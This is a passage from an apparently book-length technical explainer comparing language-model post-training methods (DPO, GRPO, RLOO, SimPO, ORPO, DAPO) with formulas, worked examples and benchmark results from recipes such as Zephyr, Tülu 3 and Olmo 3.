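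Because the true reward was known, the researchers could measure how much reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly as its reward. That version had no reward model errors, so the difference must come from how well each method optimised the objective. However, PPO's performance depends heavily on its settings, and the experiment covered only one simple task with a small model.

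The summarisation test used Reddit posts, human preferences collected by Stiennon and colleagues, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. PPO's results fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's were more stable. DPO also beat best-of-N sampling, in which the SFT model writes N responses and the one a reward model scores highest is chosen. On news articles, without further training, the same DPO model won 36% of comparisons and the same PPO model 26%.

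Human volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. When GPT-4 was the judge, the winning method depended on the prompt. DPO won 54% of comparisons when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but 47% when it didn't mention length.

For dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged DPO's responses better than the preferred responses in the dataset, and about as good as or better than the best of 128 samples chosen by a reward model. The test had no adequate PPO baseline. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute. GPT-4 also made mistakes as a judge. For the question "what is 7 plus 2", it chose the answer "11" over a rambling DPO response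 that began with the correct answer.

These results supported the claim that DPO could match PPO with far less compute, but they came from small models, one group's PPO runs and a judge sensitive to its instructions. Lambert writes that several controlled comparisons have since found that reinforcement learning performs slightly better.

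## GRPO and SimPO: training without a value model or a reference model

DPO avoids the value model by not using reinforcement learning. In 2024, researchers showed that reinforcement learning on language models can also work without a value model, by comparing several responses to the same prompt. The best-known algorithms that do this are group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). SimPO and ORPO, also from 2024, are alternatives to DPO that need no reference model. By 2025, many developers who trained models to reason had dropped the reference model from reinforcement learning as well.

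### A baseline from other responses

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to avoid training PPO's value model, which is often as large as the policy and hard to make accurate at every token.

GRPO samples a group of G responses to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of response i gets this advantage. The objective otherwise resembles PPO's:

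maximise the average over the group of (1/|y_i|) Σ_t {min[ρ_t A_i, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i] − β KL_t}

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in the response. PPO for language models subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO makes it a separate term, so the penalty does not affect the advantages. For each token, KL_t = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1. This is zero when the policy and the reference model give the token the same probability, and positive otherwise.

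RLOO dates from 2019, and Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied it to RLHF. Its baseline is the average reward of the other responses, and it does not divide by the standard deviation:

A_i = r_i − mean of the other responses' rewards

Suppose the policy in the A, B, C example produces a group of four responses: A, A, B and C. Their rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.83.

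| Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| A | 0 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C | 2 | 1.51 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being scored. Lambert explains that RLOO meets this condition. GRPO's average includes the response's own reward, but this changes only the scale of the advantages. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantages in the table are exactly three quarters of RLOO's, and in a group of 64 they would be 63/64.

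### Why one number per response can be enough

If the only reward comes at the end of a response, every token in it has the same reward still to come. The final reward minus a baseline is therefore a valid but noisy estimate of each token's advantage.

In the version of the example where A and C share their first token, the noise averages out. With the expected reward of 0.7 as the baseline, the shared token gets an advantage of 1.3 when C follows and −0.7 when A follows. A follows five times out of seven, so the average is −0.13. An accurate value model would give that number straight away, but the response-level method needs many samples to approach it.

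Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this noise matters little in RLHF, because the policy starts from a trained model that puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. They varied λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the value model's intermediate predictions. The reward was highest at λ = 1, which ignores those predictions, and fell steadily as λ decreased to 0. They also found that PPO's clip took effect less than 5% of the time and that removing it slightly improved the reward.

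These experiments used a context of only 512 tokens. In a 20,000-token solution, or a task in which an agent takes hundreds of steps, one mistake can make the whole attempt fail, and GRPO then lowers the probability of the correct steps as well as the mistake. Averaging over many samples corrects this, but long samples take a lot of compute to generate. An accurate value model could locate the mistake, but accurate predictions are also hardest to achieve in long responses.

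*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each step of a solution. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. This assigns credit more finely than a single score for the whole solution would, without a value model, but the developer needs a reward model that can judge partial solutions.

### RLOO compared with PPO

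Ahmadian and colleagues compared the algorithms on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, using Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters and Llama with 7 billion. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's response to the one in the dataset:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Value model, with λ = 1 and no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
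| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The second and third rows give the fairest test of the value model. Replacing it with a running average of past rewards, which takes almost no memory, did not worsen results on any of the three tasks. Using several responses per prompt then improved results further.

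The large gap between RLOO and PPO is less reliable. With Llama, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, versus about 60 for RLOO, which suggests something went wrong in the PPO run. The researchers relied on GPT-4's judgements without checking them against people's, and they did not study over-optimisation.

*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses to each. This raised the model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which is harder. The policy was updated only once after each round of sampling, so the probability ratio was always 1 and the clip never took effect. The paper does not include a PPO run from the same starting model, so its results cannot show whether GRPO does better than PPO.

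### The effect of dividing by length and standard deviation

GRPO makes two divisions that RLOO does not, and both change which responses have the most influence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed these divisions in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* after noticing that reasoning models write longer and longer responses during training, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning.

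The factor 1/|y_i| divides each answer's advantage by its length, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones and, among correct answers, favours short ones. All five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues checked also divided by length, although PPO's formula does not include this step.

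The standard deviation affects the balance between prompts. Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the group has eight responses:

| Correct answers in the group | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

The division multiplies the advantages by 2 in the evenly split group and by 3 in the lopsided one. In a group of 64 with one correct answer, the multiplier would be 8. So prompts that the policy finds very easy or very hard gain influence relative to the rest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, makes the stronger claim that the formula gives its largest advantages to almost-decided prompts. That is true of the single wrong answer in the second row, but the advantages in that group, ignoring their signs, add up to 5.3, compared with 8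 in the evenly split group.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with each version. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward was barely improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, without lowering accuracy. Its advantage estimates are the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor.

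*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a further bias in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a wrong answer's true advantage is −0.01. In a group of eight with one correct answer, its estimated advantage is −0.125 before division by the standard deviation. The division changes the size of the error but does not remove it. The error cancels when averaged over all groups, because most groups contain only wrong answers and produce no update.

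The policy learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same reward. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, presents a variant of GRPO that discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The variant also averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, so each token counts equally whether its response is short or long.

### Memory without a value model

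With a learned reward model, GRPO and RLOO use three models. If each has 7 billion parameters, then by the earlier memory rule the policy needs 112 GB and the reward and reference models need 14 GB each. That totals 140 GB, while PPO needs 252 GB. If a verifier replaces the reward model, the total falls to 126 GB, the same as for DPO.

GRPO needs only a score for each response, which can come from a reward model, a judge model or a verifier. It is so closely associated with verifiers that some descriptions treat them as part of the method. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), for example, says GRPO needs no estimated reward model, but DeepSeek's original version used one.

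Sampling several responses per prompt does not have to increase the total number of responses generated. A batch of 512 responses can come from 512 prompts with one response each, or from 64 prompts with eight each. The second option gives better baselines but less variety of prompts in each batch.

### SimPO

A DPO policy can have a low loss and still give the worse response a higher probability than the better one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that this is common. They looked at training pairs that a DPO model had put in the right order by implicit reward. In almost half of them, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability per token. Only the policy generates text after training, so they proposed using its own average log-probability as the reward:

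r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) − γ)

SimPO doesn't use a reference model, so β only scales the reward and no longer penalises divergence. The margin γ sets how far the preferred response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5.

If each response in the A, B, C example is one token, with β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO's loss on "C beats A" starts at 2.89, because the SFT model gives C a probability of 0.2 and A 0.5. DPO's loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. SimPO's loss falls to 0.69 only once C is 1.65 times as likely as A, whereas DPO's would be below 0.69 while A was still almost twice as likely as C.

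Dividing a response's total log-probability by its length matters because every extra token lowers that total. Without the division, the policy would have to greatly raise the probability of a long preferred response to put it ahead of a short rejected one. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, their model produced long, repetitive text.

They compared SimPO with DPO and ORPO in four set-ups. In the two "base" set-ups, they fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves and then trained it on UltraFeedback. The "instruct" set-ups started from a developer's finished assistant and used new responses from that assistant, which a small reward model ranked. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with its own, corrected for length:

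| Starting model | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3% | 28.5% | 44.7% |

In the first set-up, SimPO's score fell to 16.8% without the margin and to 11.9% without the division by length. The results are strong evidence that DPO's reference model is not essential for good chat responses, since the researchers tuned every method and SimPO won in all four cases. However, one model judged all of these results, which came from short chat prompts. MT-Bench, another benchmark that uses GPT-4 models as judges, showed little difference between the methods.

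SimPO cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%. The memory saving is consistent with the earlier rule, by which removing the reference model saves 14 GB out of 126 GB, or about 11%. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can get the same saving with DPO by storing the reference probabilities before training.

SimPO's loss does not come from the objective of reward minus a KL penalty, so nothing in it keeps the policy close to the SFT model. In practice the policy's divergence from that model stayed fairly small, which Meng and colleagues attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the resilience of large models. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its output got worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also says SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive.

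### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, removed the separate SFT stage as well as the reference model. They had found that SFT on preferred responses alone also made the rejected responses more likely, because both are in a similar style. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) therefore adds a term to the SFT loss that compares the two responses:

loss = −(1/|preferred|) log π(preferred|x) − λ log σ(log[odds(preferred) / odds(rejected)])

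odds(y) = p / (1 − p), where p = exp((1/|y|) log π(y|x))

Here p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and |preferred| is the length of the preferred response. The weight λ is unrelated to the λ in PPO. Hong and colleagues set it to between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so learning to imitate the preferred response remains the main task. For "C beats A" in the example, C's odds are 0.25 and A's are 1. The SFT term and the unweighted odds-ratio term then both equal 1.61, so with λ = 0.1 the SFT term counts ten times as much as the odds-ratio term.

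ORPO processes two responses per pair with one model, whereas DPO normally processes them with two. The results against DPO are mixed. Hong and colleagues used a reward model to compare the two methods on OPT, a family of small open models:

| Model size | ORPO's wins over DPO, Anthropic dialogue | ORPO's wins over DPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| 350 million | 49.4% | 50.5% |
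| 1.3 billion | 70.9% | 57.8% |

They took this as a sign that ORPO's advantage grows with model size. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, scored 6.35% on AlpacaEval 2 with ORPO and 0.78% with DPO. But their DPO runs look weak, since the Llama 2 7B run produced output they could not evaluate. Meng and colleagues, who tuned DPO more thoroughly, found that it beat ORPO on the same benchmark in all four of their set-ups. Meng's group started ORPO from the same SFT model as the other methods, which they say improved its results.

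### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, setting β to 0 removes the KL penalty, so training no longer needs a reference model. GRPO with a verifier then needs only the policy's 112 GB of memory, the same as SFT.

*DAPO* reports an early large run of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, on 17,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. They dropped the KL penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from near 0% to 50%, compared with 30% in their first GRPO run. The researchers attribute the gain over that first run to other changes, such as discarding groups with identical rewards, and did not test the removal of the penalty separately.

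DAPO still clips the probability ratio to limit each update, but it raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. With the original upper limit (ε = 0.2), the incentive to make a rare token more likely ends once its probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.012, which makes it hard for the policy to learn unusual steps.

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also omits the penalty to encourage exploration. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO for all its reinforcement learning, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on DAPO's objective. Lambert writes that many developers who adapted RLHF software for reasoning have switched the penalty off entirely.

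Liu and colleagues explain that dropping the penalty is safer with a verifier than with a reward model. The penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which a reward model is accurate, but a verifier applies the same rule to every answer, however unusual.

Suppose D is a bad response to which the SFT model gives a probability of one in a million, and the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 5. With β = 1, the optimal policy would produce D about 0.005% of the time, but with β = 0 it would produce only D. Even β = 0.1 would be far too small to prevent this, so a KL penalty protects the policy only if it is large enough for the reward model's errors. A verifier that correctly marked D as wrong would give it no reward, so training would not push the policy towards it.

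Verifiers also miss some problems. An incorrect program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a check on the final answer does not measure whether the explanation is readable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy without the penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output. The original argument for the penalty still holds for qualities like tone and helpfulness, which no verifier can check.

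### The case for keeping a reference

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference model but lets part of the penalty follow the policy as it changes. It argues that PPO's two restraints, the KL penalty and the clip, conflict more as the current policy moves away from the SFT model. Fewer policies are then close to both the current policy and the SFT model, and the best policy may not be among them.

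Their objective puts both restraints into the penalty:

maximise E[A(x, y)] − β[α KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_t)]

Here π₀ is the SFT model, π_t is the current policy before the update, and α sets the balance between them. The two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty that pulls the policy towards a blend of the two models, with probabilities proportional to π₀^α × π_t^(1−α). Suppose π₀ gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and after some training π_t gives them 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6. At α = 0.5, the blend gives them 0.31, 0.31 and 0.39. The penalty now favours C, the best response, although the SFT model gave it the lowest probability.

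The SFT model still constrains the policy, because the updates stop at the optimum of the ordinary objective with a penalty of αβ. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, C's probability would settle at 0.80, compared with 0.53 under the full penalty and 1 with no penalty.

He and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. Ordinary PPO beat the starting model 80.9% of the time. PPO with the double penalty beat it 88.4% of the time, or 90.4% if it also kept the clip. Compared directly with ordinary PPO, these two versions won 58.5% and 60.4% of the time respectively. They also earned more reward at the same divergence from the SFT model, which suggests that the gain did not come only from a weaker tie to that model. The test covers a single task with a learned reward. He and colleagues call reference regularisation a "flexible, task-dependent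 design choice" and cite runs with verifiers as cases where developers can leave it out.

They also turned the objective into a simpler algorithm, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR). The policy generates responses, and the software then trains it on them as in SFT, giving each response the weight

(π₀(y|x) / π_t(y|x))^α × exp(A(x, y)/β)

The first factor reduces the weight of responses that are now much more likely than under the SFT model, and the second increases the weight of those with a higher reward than expected. DAR estimates the expected reward from samples, so it has no value model. With a learned reward model, it would need 140 GB by the memory rule, the same as GRPO with a KL penalty.

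## Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: DPO on AI-labelled pairs

DPO works with labels from any source, so developers can combine it with AI feedback. Three openly documented recipes do this: Zephyr (2023), Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025). All three begin with SFT, and Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 add reinforcement learning after DPO. The three recipes are not independent evidence, because Lambert worked on all of them and both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 come from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

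### Zephyr: GPT-4 scores other models' answers

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) appeared five months after DPO. The researchers started from Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model, and used no human labels. For SFT, they used about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from models such as Claude, Falcon and Llama. GPT-4 had rated every response on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, the researchers took the response with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They chose at random, rather than taking the lowest-rated response, to add variety and make the task harder.

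They then ran DPO with β = 0.1, which typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. The policy generated none of the responses it was trained on. The table shows what each stage added. GPT-4 judged the responses on both benchmarks, and AlpacaEval measures the win rate against an older OpenAI model.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
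| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO (final model) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

One pass of DPO added 0.36 points on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, one pass gained less than the standard error of about 1.2 points, but three passes gained five points. Training the model to imitate the same preferred responses lowered both scores, so the useful information was in the comparison with the rejected ones. DPO also needed SFT first. Without it, the model could answer a question correctly and then keep printing the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

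The final model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a much larger model that Meta had trained with RLHF on human labels. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to test AI labels or DPO. GPT-4 scores MT-Bench and also labelled the training pairs, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to favour models trained on its own judgements. They did not try to make the model safe.

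### Tülu 3: adding the policy's own responses

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. After SFT on about 939,000 prompts, they built preference pairs with an updated version of the UltraFeedback method. Four models drawn from a pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred response and a random lower-rated answer as the rejected one.

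The main addition was a set of pairs in which one response came from Tülu 3's own SFT model. DPO then compares text that the policy is likely to generate, which partly addresses the coverage problem. This set made up only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs (about 7%) for the 8-billion-parameter model. In a separate experiment, including such pairs gave better results than using only other models' responses.

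Another 19,890 pairs needed no judge. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. A response to the rewritten prompt breaks the original constraint, so it could serve as the rejected response to the original prompt.

The choice of judge had little effect on benchmark scores. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a policy on each set of labels. Average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o.

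The loss was a length-normalised version of DPO, which divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens:

loss = −log σ((β/|preferred|) log(π(preferred|x) / π_ref(preferred|x)) − (β/|rejected|) log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)))

Suppose the preferred response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. With ordinary DPO and β = 0.1, the implicit rewards become 0.4 and 0.1, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554 only because the preferred response is longer. With the length-normalised loss and Tülu 3's β of 5, both rewards become 0.05 and the loss stays at 0.693.

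In early tests on UltraFeedback, the model averaged 55.7 before preference training. Its best average afterwards was 57.3 with the length-normalised loss, 55.2 with ordinary DPO and 52.9 with SimPO. The comparison was uneven because the researchers tried six settings for the length-normalised loss, the worst of which averaged 46.8, but two for SimPO and one for ordinary DPO. They preferred DPO to PPO largely because experiments with it took less compute.

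The next table gives the average score after each stage, across 12 benchmarks for the two smaller models and 10 for the largest. The last column leaves out AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 Turbo judges.

| Parameters | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | DPO's gain | DPO's gain without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 70 billion | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
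| 405 billion | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

DPO contributed more than reinforcement learning at every size, but much of its gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which accounts for nearly 90% of the gain for the largest model. Since GPT-4o labelled the pairs and a closely related model judged the benchmark, the policy may partly have learned a style that these models rate highly. Style can't explain the whole gain, because the smallest model's score on MATH, which has definite correct answers, rose from 31.5 to 42.0. Safety scores fell at all three sizes, from 93.1 to 87.2 for the smallest model.

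In the last stage, Lambert and colleagues used a method they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They ran PPO with a KL penalty on about 30,000 prompts and gave a reward of 10 if a program accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Half the prompts were mathematics problems and half had constraints that a program could check. DPO had lowered the largest model's MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and this stage raised it to 67.3.

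Tülu 3 still trained a reward model on preferences and used it to initialise PPO's value model. Neither DPO nor the final stage used the reward model's scores as the reward.

### Olmo 3: a stronger model against a weaker one

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of model, each in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

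For Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response to each of 200,000 prompts, and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. No judge compared the responses, so this is AI feedback only in a loose sense. The labels rest on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. Some labels must be wrong, but the assumption is reasonable on average, since the two models scored 83.2 and 35.1 across ten benchmarks. The researchers call the approach delta learning, after the idea that the gap between two responses matters more than the quality of either.

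Olmo 3 tested this on a development version of its 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 70.3 after SFT. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on pairs with those responses as the preferred ones raised it to 72.9. Zephyr had shown the same pattern. SFT makes everything in a preferred response more likely, including its weaknesses. DPO's gradient subtracts the rejected response's contribution, so features the two responses share largely cancel, leaving a signal closer to their difference in quality.

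For Olmo 3 Instruct, the researchers also used pairs ranked by GPT-4.1. They first updated the Tülu 3 method with this newer judge and better models to write the responses, and got no improvement over their older dataset:

| Preference data for DPO | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Pairs from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and stronger response models | 55.4 |
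| The same, with weaker models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-rated response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 |

Ettinger and colleagues suspect that nearly all the responses in the updated dataset were good, which left little contrast within each pair. Making the rejected responses worse helped, which is evidence against choosing them at random, as Zephyr and Tülu 3 did. Combining both kinds of pair produced the final gain, but about two thirds of it came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBenchHard, so the improvement is less general than it appears from the average.

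Both sources of labels favoured long answers, because GPT judges tend to prefer them and larger models tend to write them. The researchers kept only chat pairs whose two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the model trained on shorter answers performed better after reinforcement learning. They suggest that concise reasoning made better use of that stage's 8,000-token response limit.

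The reinforcement learning stage used a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. Programs checked responses to mathematics, coding and precise instruction-following tasks, and a judge model, Qwen3 32B, scored chat responses. The recipe therefore used AI feedback twice, first in the DPO pairs and then as a reward.

Because the researchers also ran reinforcement learning directly after SFT, their results show what DPO adds when another stage follows it. These are averages over ten benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter Think model:

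| Stages | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points after SFT, and 2.2 of them remained after reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from one run, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DPO lowered scores on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, but reinforcement learning more than reversed the drop. The average model in the table scored 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after DPO and 82.3 after reinforcement learning.

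DPO's benefits may not last through a long run of reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 69.1 to 78.6 with DPO, then fell to 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and back to 69.1 after 2,300. The longer run did improve mathematics and instruction-following considerably, but the comparison of starting points doesn't show whether DPO would still have helped the other scores after so many steps.

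### The reward model's place in data preparation

Meta's Llama 3 combined DPO with human labels and kept a conventional reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using the preference data for reward modelling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. Rejection sampling here means best-of-N sampling in which the response that the reward model scores highest becomes an example for SFT. Meta then trained the resulting model with DPO on recent batches of human preferences. Meta also tried PPO, but found that it needed more compute and performed worse.

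In the example with responses A, B and C, the SFT model produces C, the best response, with probability 0.2. If it writes four responses and an accurate reward model selects the best, C is selected whenever it appears at least once, which happens 59% of the time. SFT on the selected responses would therefore move C's probability towards 0.59 before DPO began. If the reward model wrongly ranked B first, the same procedure would raise B's probability instead. DPO's reference model would then reflect that mistake, even though DPO itself never used the reward model.

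Meta's developers didn't use rejection sampling for tool use, such as web searches and running code, because it brought no gains on their benchmarks. For these tasks, annotators compared two messages at each step of a conversation and could edit one if both had major problems.

The recipes differ in what takes over the reward model's work:

| Recipe | Source of the preferences for DPO | Reward model or judge outside DPO training |
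|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | GPT-4's ratings | GPT-4, before training |
| Tülu 3 | Mostly GPT-4o's ratings | GPT-4o, before training; a reward model to initialise PPO's value model |
| Llama 3 | Human annotators | A reward model to select SFT examples |
| Olmo 3 Think | The size of the model that wrote each response | Qwen3 32B, as a judge in reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Model size and GPT-4.1's ratings | GPT-4.1, before training; Qwen3 32B, in reinforcement learning |

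DPO removes the reward model from the training loop, but the developer often still needs a model to rank or select responses beforehand. Because this happens before DPO starts, the developer can reuse the ratings in every later experiment. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams relied on this to compare many mixtures of preference data. Olmo 3 Think uses no judge for its pairs, but it needs two other models, one already known to be more capable than the other.

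### DPO in the recipes of 2026

By late 2026, DPO was still in use, but the best-known recipes for leading models centred on other methods. Lambert dates the shift to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, which made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of post-training. In his outline, DeepSeek-R1's recipe alternates SFT and reinforcement learning and has no DPO stage. Ettinger and colleagues observed in 2025 that most recent work on open reasoning models had left out preference tuning. One exception was SmolLM3, which used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning.

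In the recipe Lambert treats as characteristic of 2026, the developer starts from one SFT model and trains a specialist for each domain, using further SFT and reinforcement learning. A single student model then learns from all the specialists through on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, the relevant specialist supplies its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. In effect, this keeps the KL term of the RLHF objective, with a specialist in place of the reference model, and drops the reward.

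Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the method, according to Lambert, who lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and recent GPT models among those that use it. His outline has no separate DPO stage, but he describes the specialists as products of "older-style post-training recipes", so DPO may still be used before the final distillation.

Post-training and reinforcement learning also grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, according to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Lambert cites. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026), he says post-training went from "a fairly lightweight process" to the main driver of progress in 18 months.

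DPO would take up only a small part of such a budget even where developers still use it. Training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with DPO took 10 hours on eight GPUs. Reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 15 days on a larger cluster, which the team reduced to six days by improving its software.

Other sources from 2026 still treat DPO as a standard method. *WildTrace* (2026), an October paper on detecting training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main techniques in modern post-training, though it does not count how many developers use each. The evidence from image generation is firmer. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) examined ten technical reports published between April 2025 and April 2026 and found that developers in that field had settled on combining DPO with GRPO.

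## PPO and DPO tested on the same data

Published recipes are weak evidence of whether PPO or DPO is the better optimiser, because they also differ in their models, data and labels. Two studies from 2024 tested both methods with the same starting models and preference data. PPO performed better in both, by a wide margin in one and a narrow margin in the other. Later comparisons on newer models have been less favourable to PPO.

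### A theorem about where DPO can end up

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) begin by noting that DPO often led academic benchmarks, even though ChatGPT and Claude were trained with reinforcement learning on a reward model. They prove that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it.

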